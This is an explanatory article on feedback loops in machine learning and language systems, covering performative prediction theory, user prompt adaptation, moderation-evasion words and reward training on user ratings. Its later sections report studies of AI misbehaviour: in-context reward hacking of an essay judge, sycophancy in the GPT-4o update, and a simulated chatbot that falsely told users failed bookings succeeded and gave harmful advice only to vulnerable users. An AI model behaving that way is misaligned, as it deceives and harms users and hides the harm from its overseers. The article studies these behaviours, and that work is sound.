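A stable point may exist when ρ is above 1, but finding it can be very hard. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that when ρ is just above 1, the problem is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which computer scientists expect no efficient method. This holds even with a simple quadratic loss and data that shift in proportion to the model. It is a worst-case result, so a stable point may still be easy to find in particular systems.

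Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by having a company pick at random among the successive models a learning algorithm produces, instof relying on a single model. The algorithm must have "no regret", meaning that over many rounds its average loss falls to that of the best single model in hindsight. The resulting mixture is approximately stable, which means that no single model would have done noticeably better on the data the mixture induced. The proof makes no assumption about how people react.

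One such algorithm retrains on all the data so far instead of the latest batch. The writing assistant then forecasts the average of all past outcomes, which gives 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43 and so on. The forecasts approach one half, and the squared error falls to about 0.25. The old examples keep the latest reaction from pushing the forecast to the opposite extreme. But they can make the model less accurate if meanings are also changing for external reasons, as January's "agent" messages did for the message classifier.

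Another obstacle is the number of models a company has to deploy. Farina and Perdomo suggest that a large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release only a few dozen models a year. Their newer algorithm finds a stable mixture in roughly d·log(1/e) deployments, where d is the number of adjustable parameters and e is the permitted error. They show that when e is small, no method can do much better in the worst case. With 20 parameters and an error of 0.001, the formula gives about 138 deployments, or several years of releases. That might be tolerable for a few routing thresholds, but the number of deployments would be impractical for a language model with billions of weights.

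### When the outside world moves as well

So far the model has been the only cause of drift. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, add external drift by treating each round's data as a mixture:

data in round t = (1−w)·D(θ) + w·P(t)

P(t) is a distribution that the model doesn't affect, such as messages from customers who have never learned how the model behaves, and w is its share of the data. The model influences only the rest of the data, so the contraction factor falls from εL/μ to (1−w)εL/μ. If εL/μ is 1.5, retraining may run away when all the data are self-influenced, but setting w to one half lowers the factor to 0.75, and retraining is certain to contract.

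What it contracts towards can now move. Each round has its own stable point, and Lee and Zrnic bound how far it travels between rounds. If w is constant and the external data move by v per round, the stable point moves by at most

wLv / (μ − (1−w)εL)

The table shows this for μ = L = 1. The last two columns are upper bounds, in multiples of v. The lag is the eventual distance between the deployed model and that round's stable point.

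| Sensitivity ε | External share w | Contraction factor | Movement per round | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.50 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.00 | 8.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 1.06 | 1.25 |

The first three rows show the trade-off that Lee and Zrnic describe. More external data make the loop settle faster but also make the stable point move more. Their formula implies that this trade-off holds only while εL/μ is below 1. When self-influence is stronger, as in the last three rows, a larger external share both improves the contraction and tightens the bound on how far the stable point moves, because strong feedback magnifies every external change.

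Lee and Zrnic tested the trade-off in a simulation based on the credit records of 30,000 people, in which applicants changed some of their details to suit the model. When the external group changed at random every round, retraining did best if the external share shrank quickly. When the group stayed the same, the order reversed, and retraining did best with external data alone. Because the researchers programmed the applicants' reactions, the simulation illustrates the mathematics but is weak evidence about how real applicants behave.

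Aiming for the optimal model instead of the stable one involves a similar trade-off. External drift makes the optimal model harder to track, and self-influence can give the risk several local minima, so a method that always moves downhill may stop at one that isn't the lowest.

### A stable signal can outlast strong feedback

The results above require the model's influence to be small or diluted by external data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) allows a large influence but assumes that part of what the model predicts, which Hardt calls the stable signal, doesn't depend on the model.

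Suppose a system predicts how much readers will approve of a phrasing, with 0 as neutral. Let s be the approval the phrasing deserves, and f(t) the system's prediction in round t. The system uses phrasings with high predicted approval more often, which affects what readers think of them. The average approval it records is a·s + b·f(t), where a is the strength of the signal and b the strength of the feedback. The feedback b is positive if readers come to like what they see often, which makes the loop reinforce itself, and negative if they tire of it.

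Retraining then looks for the f that minimises the squared error plus a penalty δf², which discourages extreme scores. The minimum is at

f(t+1) = (a·s + b·f(t)) / (1+δ)

Each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by b/(1+δ). The score therefore settles at a·s/(1+δ−b) if b lies between −(1+δ) and 1+δ. The next table starts from f = 0 with a = s = 1.

| b | δ | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Limit |
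|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 1.94 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 3.64 | 5.37 | 7.44 | none |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.20 | 1.63 | 1.97 | 2.24 | 3.33 |

In the first row, approval of the phrasing settles at 2 and the prediction is exactly right, but the system itself caused half of that approval. In the second row, readers tire of the phrasing, and the score swings above and below 0.67 by smaller and smaller amounts. In the third row, each score adds more than its own value to the next, so the scores grow without limit.

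The penalty in the last row stops the runaway but makes the prediction less accurate. When the score settles at 3.33, the system records an approval of 1 + 1.2 × 3.33 = 5, so the prediction stays a third too low permanently. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that penalties of this kind can remove the meaningful stable points of the original problem. That loss matters little in this example. The original problem's stable point is −5, because 1 + 1.2 × (−5) = −5, and a system that started there would predict dislike for a good phrasing, rarely use it, and record the dislike it had predicted.

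The penalty changes the scores but not their order, if b is the same for every phrasing. A second phrasing with s = 0.5 would settle at 1.67, half the score of the first. Hardt concludes that retraining recovers the direction of the stable signal, meaning the relative scores, but not its size. In Hardt's example, a click depends 90% on where the platform displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, yet retraining eventually ranks items by quality. With b = 0.9 and no penalty, however, removing 99% of the initial error takes 44 rounds, or more than three and a half years of monthly retraining.

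The ranking can be wrong if feedback is stronger for some phrasings than for others. Suppose phrasing A has s = 1 and b = 0.5, and phrasing B has s = 1.2 and b = 0. B is the better phrasing, but without a penalty A settles at 2 and B at 1.2. Hardt's formula gives B the higher score only if δ is above 2. A stronger penalty thus brings the ranking closer to the signal but makes the predictions less accurate.

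Hardt's other remedy is normalisation. After each round, the developer rescales the list of scores to a fixed size (the squares sum to 1) before deploying them. This suits a system that needs only a ranking. If φ is the angle between the list of scores and the list of signals, each round multiplies tan(φ/2) by at most b/(a+b), which is below 1 for any positive b. The angle therefore shrinks towards zero unless the scores start out exactly opposite to the signals.

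For example, suppose two phrasings have signals of 0.8 and 0.6, but the first model scores them 0 and 1. Feedback is three times as strong as the signal (a = 1, b = 3). With normalisation, the better phrasing takes the lead at the seventh retraining. Without normalisation or a penalty, the scores become 0.8 and 3.6, then 3.2 and 11.4, and the worse phrasing stays ahead forever. The old scores grow so large that adding the signal again barely changes them. Normalisation keeps them small enough for the signal's effect to accumulate.

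Hardt proves similar results for predicted probabilities and for feedback in which one item's score affects another's. Hardt also extends the argument to language models trained partly on their own text.

### How well the assumptions fit language systems

The first mismatch is that the condition of Perdomo and colleagues needs a loss that is convex, or bowl-shaped, in the model's parameters, and a neural network's loss isn't. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) require the loss to be convex only in the model's predictions, as common losses such as squared error are. They prove that retraining then converges to a stable model or to a small region around one.

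In exchange, they need a stricter limit on how people react. Their measure of change, the χ² divergence, is infinite if one model's data contain something that another model's data never do. Their example is a social media filter that rejects a post, after which the user rewords it and tries again. In their simulation, the altered details come from the range already in circulation, and neural networks reached stable classifiers. A user who coins a new word to get past the filter would violate the limit. Hardt's theorems also require that no model causes wholly new inputs to appear, so new slang and code words are a problem for both.

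Developers also rarely retrain from scratch on a complete new dataset. They more often continue from the existing weights and move part of the way to the new optimum. With b = −1.5 and no penalty, full retraining runs 0, 1, −0.5, 1.75 and swings ever wider. Moving only halfway to each new optimum gives 0, 0.5, 0.375, 0.406 and settles at 0.4. Hardt's analysis of gradient descent, which takes many small steps, also implies that retraining settles for any b below 1+δ, however negative, if the steps are small enough. If b is above 1+δ, smaller steps only slow the runaway.

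The basic theorems also assume unlimited data. With finite samples, each round's estimation error affects the next round's data and therefore the next model. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, studied this in several settings, including a program that routes prompts among language models and learns from the responses its choices produce. They found that standard confidence regions, which account for only the latest round's sampling error, often failed to contain the stable point.

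In Hardt's recursion with no penalty, if each round adds an independent error with variance σ², the errors accumulate to a variance of σ²/(1−b²). At b = 0.9, the true margin of error is about 2.3 times the one estimated from the latest batch. Rodemann, Fischer and colleagues (2026) find a more general limit of this sort, in that a model learns less from data the more it affects them.

The distribution map has no memory, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note, so it assumes that people react to each model as if it were the first. But customers who have learned to write "cancel" will probably go on doing so after the company changes the routing rule. They react to what they believe about the system, and Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues show that this belief can differ from the actual system by design, when an institution discloses one model and decides with another. Farina and Perdomo's results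 on mixtures extend to data that depend on the whole history of deployed models, which the simple condition ε < μ/L does not cover.

Hardt's result depends most on the assumption that s is fixed. If s changes for external reasons, part of the result still holds. As long as b stays within the limits, the effect of the starting point still fades, and the scores settle if s eventually settles or follow a regular cycle if s does. But if s keeps changing, the scores have no fixed value to reach, and comparing successive models no longer reveals b.

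The system will also be out of date, and positive feedback makes the delay longer. If s rises steadily and there is no penalty, the score follows its moving stable point with a delay of 1/(1−b) rounds, which is one round without feedback, two at b = 0.5 and ten at b = 0.9. At b = 0.9, a system retrained monthly would rank phrasings by the tastes of ten months earlier.

The result fails if the system changes s. Suppose that s, readers' underlying taste for a phrasing, moves a tenth of the way towards the system's score in every round. With b = 0.5, the score settled at 2 when s was fixed, but now it passes 2 at the sixth retraining and keeps growing by about 7% a round, even though b is well below 1. A penalty larger than b stops the growth, but then the score and the taste both shrink towards zero, because nothing outside the loop sustains them. Normalisation keeps the scores finite, but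 the final ranking depends partly on which phrasings the first model happened to score highly.

Hardt's theorem is therefore more reassuring for some tasks than for others. Code has a strong, stable signal, because whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on how often a coding assistant has suggested it. The stable signal is probably weaker for approval of a phrasing, since readers respond partly to familiarity. There may be hardly any stable signal for the meaning of a word, because a word means what people use it to mean, and a widely used language system can change how they use it.

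## Feedback loops that run while the model's weights stay fixed

A feedback loop can run without retraining because a language system can cause its inputs to keep changing after its developers stop updating the weights. Users may learn how to write to it, its earlier output may become part of its later input, or people may replace words that trigger an automated filter.

### Users learn what works

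In one feedback loop, users try different wordings and see how the model responds. They keep the wordings that seem to work, drop the others, and bring new kinds of tasks if earlier ones went well. The model's inputs then differ from those it received at launch.

The best causal evidence comes from image generators. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes a December 2023 experiment that gave 1,893 people at least ten attempts each to reproduce a target picture. Each person was randomly assigned either OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or the more capable DALL-E 3 and did not know which. People with DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24% longer on average, and the gap widened over successive attempts.

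The researchers ran both groups' prompts through both models and measured how closely the pictures matched the target. Prompts written for DALL-E 2 scored 0.0084 higher on DALL-E 3, and prompts written for DALL-E 3 scored a further 0.0079 higher on that model. The total gain was modest, at about 0.19 standard deviations, and about half of it came from what people had learned to write. The longer prompts written for DALL-E 3 gave no significant benefit on DALL-E 2. Each person used a fixed model, and similar people wrote different prompts depending on the model, which is the effect that D(θ) describes.

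Those participants could compare each result with a target, and the best fifth earned a bonus. Ordinary users seem to adapt much less. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed 11,905 apparently new users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. Over a typical user's history, sentences became 6–10% longer, and the number of different purposes and subjects fell by 10–30%.

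Copilot's users as a group changed about three times as much. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of tasks, while requests to generate text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Most of this change came from newcomers with different habits. If established users write ten-word sentences and newcomers write fifteen-word ones, the average rises by 25% once newcomers supply half the messages, even though no one's writing has changed. Such a shift is input drift, but it is self-caused only if the system's behaviour attracted the newcomers.

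Phrasing in particular seems to settle quickly. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) studied 7,955 users of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and separated what people asked for from how they asked. Its fitted curves imply that after 20 sessions a regular user has made about 14 kinds of request but used only three or four kinds of phrasing, two of them within the first five sessions. Users also did not converge on a common style. That counts against the idea that people gradually discover the wording a model handles best, although different tasks may well suit different wordings.

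People who wrote "please" in their first five sessions used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Zhu and colleagues see this as a sign that early experience shapes later habits, but the same pattern would appear if some people were just more polite by temperament. Their regression gives each user their own baseline, but it can't fully separate the two explanations because early use of "please" is also fixed for each user.

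A new model may weaken these habits. Among 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the first GPT-4 prompts differed more from the last GPT-3.5 prompts than those last prompts differed from one another. However, the comparison between models also spans more time, and these people had chosen to switch. WildChat is also an unusual sample, because Hicke and Tomlinson found that its users most resemble Copilot's heaviest users.

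Anthropic (2026) reports that people who had signed up for its chatbot Claude at least six months earlier were about five percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. The difference was three points within the same narrow task, and four after further controls such as country and choice of model. These users may have learned to use Claude better. Anthropic acknowledges that early adopters may instead have been different from the start, and that disappointed users may have left. This second explanation is plausible because the heaviest users in the Copilot data already behaved differently in their earliest conversations.

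Studies over longer periods find bigger changes, but the models also changed during those periods. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) analysed the ChatGPT histories of 300 people from January 2023 to October 2025. The share who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a month rose from around 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025. Each person's topics also became more varied, the opposite of the Copilot result. All participants had at least 100 conversations, and heavier use in later months could by itself have raised the measured variety.

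This fits a remark in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains why the company withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o. OpenAI wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it "didn't see as much even a year ago". It gave no figures, and the model also changed during that year, through five major updates.

A model can also change what users write next simply by making a suggestion, even if the users haven't learned anything. Karnam and colleagues found that users followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions or follow-up questions in about 11% of conversations before GPT-4o's release and almost 50% afterwards. Although the increase came with a new model, this feedback operates at every turn while the weights stay fixed.

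There is little evidence that individuals keep adapting to an unchanged text model over months. The clearest shift in how they write may come on the first day. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang and Yu (2025) compared messages that customers sent to human agents with messages sent to a chatbot. The messages to humans scored 14.5% higher on politeness and 5.3% higher on grammar, but were no clearer or more informative. A company that trains a chatbot on old transcripts of customers writing to human agents would face this difference at launch.

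A shift from courteous paragraphs to terse messages like "paris next month. flights hotels?" is input drift, because the wording changes but the user needs the same help. Training on more styles may help. A classifier trained on the original messages plus blunter and more formal rewrites was 2.9% more accurate on chatbot messages than one trained on the originals alone, though it also had about three times as many training examples, which could account for some of the gain.

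New uses can also cause concept drift if the model receives too little context to distinguish them from earlier ones. For example, the message "I'm stuck, what should I do?" might once have come mostly from programmers and now come more often from people in unhappy relationships.

### Earlier outputs become later inputs

The model also adapts within a conversation. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) compared word choice across eight languages and found that people adjust their wording about as much to a model as to another person, while models adjust to users more than people do.

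A model with fixed weights can do this because the application sends it the conversation so far along with each new message. If u stands for a user's message and y for a reply, the input at the third turn is

x₃ = (u₁, y₁, u₂, y₂, u₃)

Two of the five parts are the model's own text. Stored memory carries this text from one session to the next, and an agent can also encounter the effects of its earlier actions in files it has edited or in people's replies to its posts. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) points out that revised outputs are lost when an episode ends, while changes to an agent's stored memory, skills and surrounding software accumulate indefinitely.

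Feedback loops can lead to in-context reward hacking even without any training. The model's output scores better and better on some measure but doesn't improve at what the measure stands for. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration, with GPT-3.5 as both the author and the judge of college application essays. The judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 and gave advice, the author revised the essay, and the cycle ran five times. Human readers separately scored each version using the same criteria.

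The judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which stopped improving and fell in the last round. A second copy of the judge, which saw each essay without the history, gave scores close to the human ones, so the use of a model as judge does not by itself explain the gap. The gap also became statistically insignificant when author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds, even though one of them then saw more text than in the shortest shared history. When they saw the same history, a longer one made the problem worse. Human and model scores both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation, where the standard is probably least open to interpretation.

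The experiment started from only 23 essays and used old models. GPT-4 showed a milder version of the effect, and human scores were still rising in the later rounds. In concurrent work, a different group, led by Alexander Pan, had a model repeatedly rewrite tweets to increase engagement, and the tweets became more toxic. The readers were simulated, so the result shows only what could happen on a social network.

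Feeding a model's output back into its prompt can make its answers more alike rather than push them further in one direction. In January 2026, *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* compared repeated runs of the same prompt with runs in which each answer was added to the next prompt. It measured word overlap, the number of different words two answers share divided by the number of different words in either. With the randomness setting at 0.7, reuse raised the average overlap from 0.52 to 0.71 for gpt-4o-mini and from 0.47 to 0.63 for a small Llama model. At zero randomness, overlap rose from 0.89 to 0.97 for gpt-4o-mini but fell from 0.97 to 0.91 for the Llama model. Word overlap does not measure whether the answers stayed correct.

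*Drift No More?* (2025) argues that a model's departure from the user's original instructions can also level off over a long conversation. The arithmetic is the same as in Hardt's model of approval scores. If each turn keeps 80% of the previous departure and adds 1, the departure settles at 5. If a reminder lowers the share kept to 60%, it settles at 2.5.

Newer models remain sensitive to the context they accumulate. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models to choose between opposing statements, gave them a task, and then asked again. Some tasks were ten-round debates between two models about moral dilemmas and about whether to answer unsafe requests. In others, models read political works the researchers had chosen, or did their own research. The researchers also tested whether the models acted differently, for example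 by choosing a different tool. The table shows the percentage of answers or actions that changed.

| Model | Answers after debate | Actions after debate | Answers after assigned reading | Answers after own research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
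| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 |

The smallest figures could be ordinary variation between runs, but the debate figures are much too large for that. Debate and research are both feedback loops, because the model's replies affect what its opponent writes next, and in research the model chooses what to read. Assigned reading is not a loop, because the model has no influence on the text. In a debate, however, half of the new text comes from the opponent and is meant to persuade. Every model's answers changed less after research than after assigned reading, but the amount and slant of the text also differed, so this doesn't show that choosing its own sources makes a model's answers change less.

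Much less is known about feedback loops through stored memory. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) presents a scenario, without measurements, of how one might develop. An assistant infers from earlier messages that a user is anxious to keep a job. When the user later says they are too tired to write a report, the assistant treats the refusal as a request for an easier way to finish it. The assistant's reply is added to the stored record, where it supports the same interpretation next time. OpenAI saw cases in which memory made flattery worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it in general.

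Loops through history and memory produce input drift. The right score for an essay doesn't depend on what the judge has read before, but the earlier reading becomes part of the judge's input and makes its scores less accurate. An agent that acts on the world can also cause concept drift. After it rewrites a program, the right answer to "Which tests fail?" may change, and the agent may get it wrong if it relies on a note it stored before the rewrite.

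### Substitutes for words that moderation flags

People also adapt to systems that judge their language. When a platform's filter removes or hides posts that contain certain words, or users believe it does, some users switch to a substitute. Others work out its meaning from context and repeat it. If the platform then flags the substitute, the cycle can begin again. The vocabulary the filter receives can therefore shift even if its weights don't change.

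A well-known English example is "unalive", which TikTok users adopted in place of "kill" or "dead". Existing words can also acquire new senses, as happened in Chinese. In the 2000s, when the government was promoting a "harmonious society", internet users began to say that a deleted post had been "harmonised". When that word became sensitive too, they wrote "river crab", which sounds almost the same in Mandarin, and it also came to mean censorship.

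Chancellor, Pater and colleagues measured a related process in a 2016 study of 2.5 million Instagram posts from communities that promoted eating disorders. After Instagram restricted some of their tags in 2012, variant spellings spread and became more elaborate. The study is only indirect evidence about how people respond to a language model, because the restrictions applied to particular tags and users respelled existing words rather than giving them new meanings. It does show that a community can keep changing its vocabulary for years after a restriction begins.

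A newly coined word such as "unalive" causes input drift because it was rare or absent in the filter's training data, but the correct label for an existing sentence has not changed. A new sense for an old word causes concept drift, at least in posts too short to show which sense is meant. The new sense of "agent" had this effect on the message classifier.

Concept drift is harder for the platform to handle. Suppose 30 of every 100 short posts containing an ordinary word now use it as a substitute for something the platform prohibits. A filter that ignores the word misses all 30, and one that blocks it removes the 70 innocent posts too. Blocking the word also gives the people who wrote those 70 a reason to use a different one.

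## User ratings and other rewards as a training signal

People change their wording to suit a filter even if nobody retrains it. When developers train a language system on people's reactions to its answers, the system changes too, and its new answers produce the next set of reactions.

Ratings may come from users, who give an answer a thumbs-up, or from paid annotators, who pick the better of two answers. Reinforcement learning needs scores for far more answers than people will rate, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. The language model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. After release, users rate the new model's answers, and developers may also collect some of those answers as examples for the next model to imitate.

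### How a small preference compounds

Developers commonly add a penalty for moving far from the model that a round of training started with. The ideal result of one round is then

new P(y) = old P(y) · exp(r(y)/κ) / Z

Here y is a possible answer, r(y) is its reward, κ is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose a verbal habit, such as opening with "Great question", adds a fixed amount g to an answer's reward, and answers with and without it are otherwise alike. Each round then multiplies the odds of the habit (the share of answers with it divided by the share without it) by exp(g/κ).

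If that factor is 1.5 and the habit starts in 0.1% of answers, the odds are 7.6 times higher after five rounds, and the habit appears in about 0.75% of answers.

| Rounds of training | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with the habit | 0.1% | 0.75% | 5.5% | 30% | 77% |

The first round adds the habit to one answer in 2,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, testers would need about 78,000 answers from each version, and they would have to know which habit to count. Users usually notice only after several rounds.

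The increase compounds only because each round starts from the previous round's model. If developers penalized distance from the original model in every round, and the rewards stayed the same, the odds would rise by half once and then stop.

Whether the habit keeps growing also depends on where the scores come from. Readers who see "Great question" in every third answer may get tired of it. Fresh ratings would then lower g, and the habit would settle at the share where g reaches zero. But if the developer keeps using the old reward model, which predicts the reactions of people who saw the phrase once in a thousand answers, the model will keep rewarding the habit however common it becomes.

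### What users' ratings reward

The best evidence from real users comes from Meta's chatbot, where people can attach a heart to a message. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would get a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, varying only the weight given to predicted hearts and keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

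| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful, asked about half as many follow-up questions, and said goodbye more often. With the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who typed gibberish. The likely reason is that people tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, so the reward model gave farewells high scores.

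The goodbyes can't have earned many of the extra hearts. Only about 0.1% of messages originally got a heart, so a 28% increase means 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The same version produced about 2,080 more messages with "bye" per 100,000. Even if these had still been twice as likely as average to get a heart, they would account for only two of the 28. Most of the gain probably came from the cheerful tone, and the goodbyes spread because the reward model overvalued them.

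Before the training, that reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that each of ten earlier versions of the chatbot received. But none of those versions had been trained to raise the score, so the test couldn't show what would happen when one was. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

The experiment completed only one cycle of the feedback loop, since the hearts users gave the new versions were not used to train another reward model. It therefore shows that users' reactions can create a verbal habit, but not whether the habit would have kept growing.

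*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of repeatedly improving chatbots in production, lists four ways in which users' reactions mislead a reward model:

- Users rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question. They wait for the final answer, so the reward model favours long answers over questions.
- They often react at the end of a conversation, where flattery and pleasantries are common.
- Some activities, such as romantic role-play, have a different ratio of positive to negative ratings from others, such as making images. A reward model can score well by recognising the activity without judging the answer.
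- A user who was already happy several turns ago tends to rate the latest answer well too.

After an attempt to train on users' reactions failed, the developers stopped using these signals as direct rewards and kept them only as extra scores for choosing among candidate answers. Their models of users' reactions had agreed closely with their main reward model, as Meta's had with heart reactions from live users. A high correlation on answers from ordinary models is evidently weak evidence that a score will stay reliable once a model is trained to raise it.

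The evidence on training on ratings over several rounds is older and comes from simulations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had one language model play the users of another. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest version, labelled the best- and worst-rated ones, and trained on the labels. The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of the tests.

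Within a few rounds of training, a therapy chatbot encouraged drug use in users who wanted to hear that it was fine. A booking assistant told users that their booking had succeeded when the tool had returned an error, because the simulated users could not see the error and gave bad ratings when the assistant mentioned it. In a variant of the therapy test, only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice, and the model learned to give it to them while behaving properly with nearly everyone else.

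The researchers wrote these simulated users to reward harmful answers, and the background text for the vulnerable ones hinted that they were gullible or dependent. Real users may give fainter clues. The result still shows how averages can hide harm. When 2% of users are vulnerable, a model can give harmful advice to all of them and the overall rate will be just 2% if other users get none. The trained models also often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

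Some people also steer a system towards bad behaviour on purpose. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to learn from conversations, and withdrew it within a day because users had got it to post racist abuse. Tay is a better example of hostile input than of training on ratings, because some of those posts only repeated what users had told Tay to repeat, and Microsoft published little about how the system learned.

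### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users is the best-known case of users' ratings being used in a model's training. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

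OpenAI wrote that, besides flattering users, the update validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. During training, the company combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, it added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. It believed the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

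OpenAI has not published the weights it gave each reward signal, but an example with invented numbers illustrates how this can happen even if the ratings stay the same. Suppose the primary signal favours a candid answer and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings favour a flattering one.

| Answer | Primary score | Thumbs score | Total with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Total with weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
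| Candid | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

The flattering answer gets a higher total reward than the candid one once thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have more than a third of the weight. A developer who raises that weight from 0.2 to 0.3 sees only that the candid answer's lead shrinks, but a further increase to 0.4 reverses the direction of training, so each training step makes flattery more common.

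OpenAI's checks did not catch the problem. Its offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", although most of their concern was about tone and style. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

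The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, but the new reward signal had already trained the model to get more thumbs-up. It should therefore do well on that measure whether or not its answers are better. The testers' impressions were at least a separate source of information.

It is unclear how much user ratings contributed to the shift in GPT-4o's behavior, because the same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself but that together they may have caused the shift. It described user feedback as "likely amplifying" the shift, though it had said more bluntly in its first statement that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". Han and colleagues' experiment is better evidence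 about cause, because they varied only the weight on hearts. The GPT-4o case mainly shows that a company with extensive testing can release such a model to hundreds of millions of people.

### The goblins of GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

Rewards that don't come from users can also spread a habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one that lasted through several models. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

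The increase after GPT-5.4 was larger, and this time OpenAI found that it was concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. Nerdy's system prompt asked for playful language, which explains some of the difference.

Training explained more of it. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin", and did so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. So the reward came from personality training, not from users' ratings. Users did prompt the first investigation by complaining.

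OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training creature words also became more common without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions under Nerdy had tripled from 3% to 9% of answers, mentions elsewhere might have risen from 0.04% to 0.12%. We would expect roughly this pattern if training multiplies the odds of a word by the same factor everywhere instead of tying the word to one personality.

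The habit also passed from one model to the next through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example text. Developers take some of these examples from models' answers. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. An answer rewarded for its playful style could thus enter the fine-tuning data, and a model trained on it could learn to mention the same creature without ever having received the reward.

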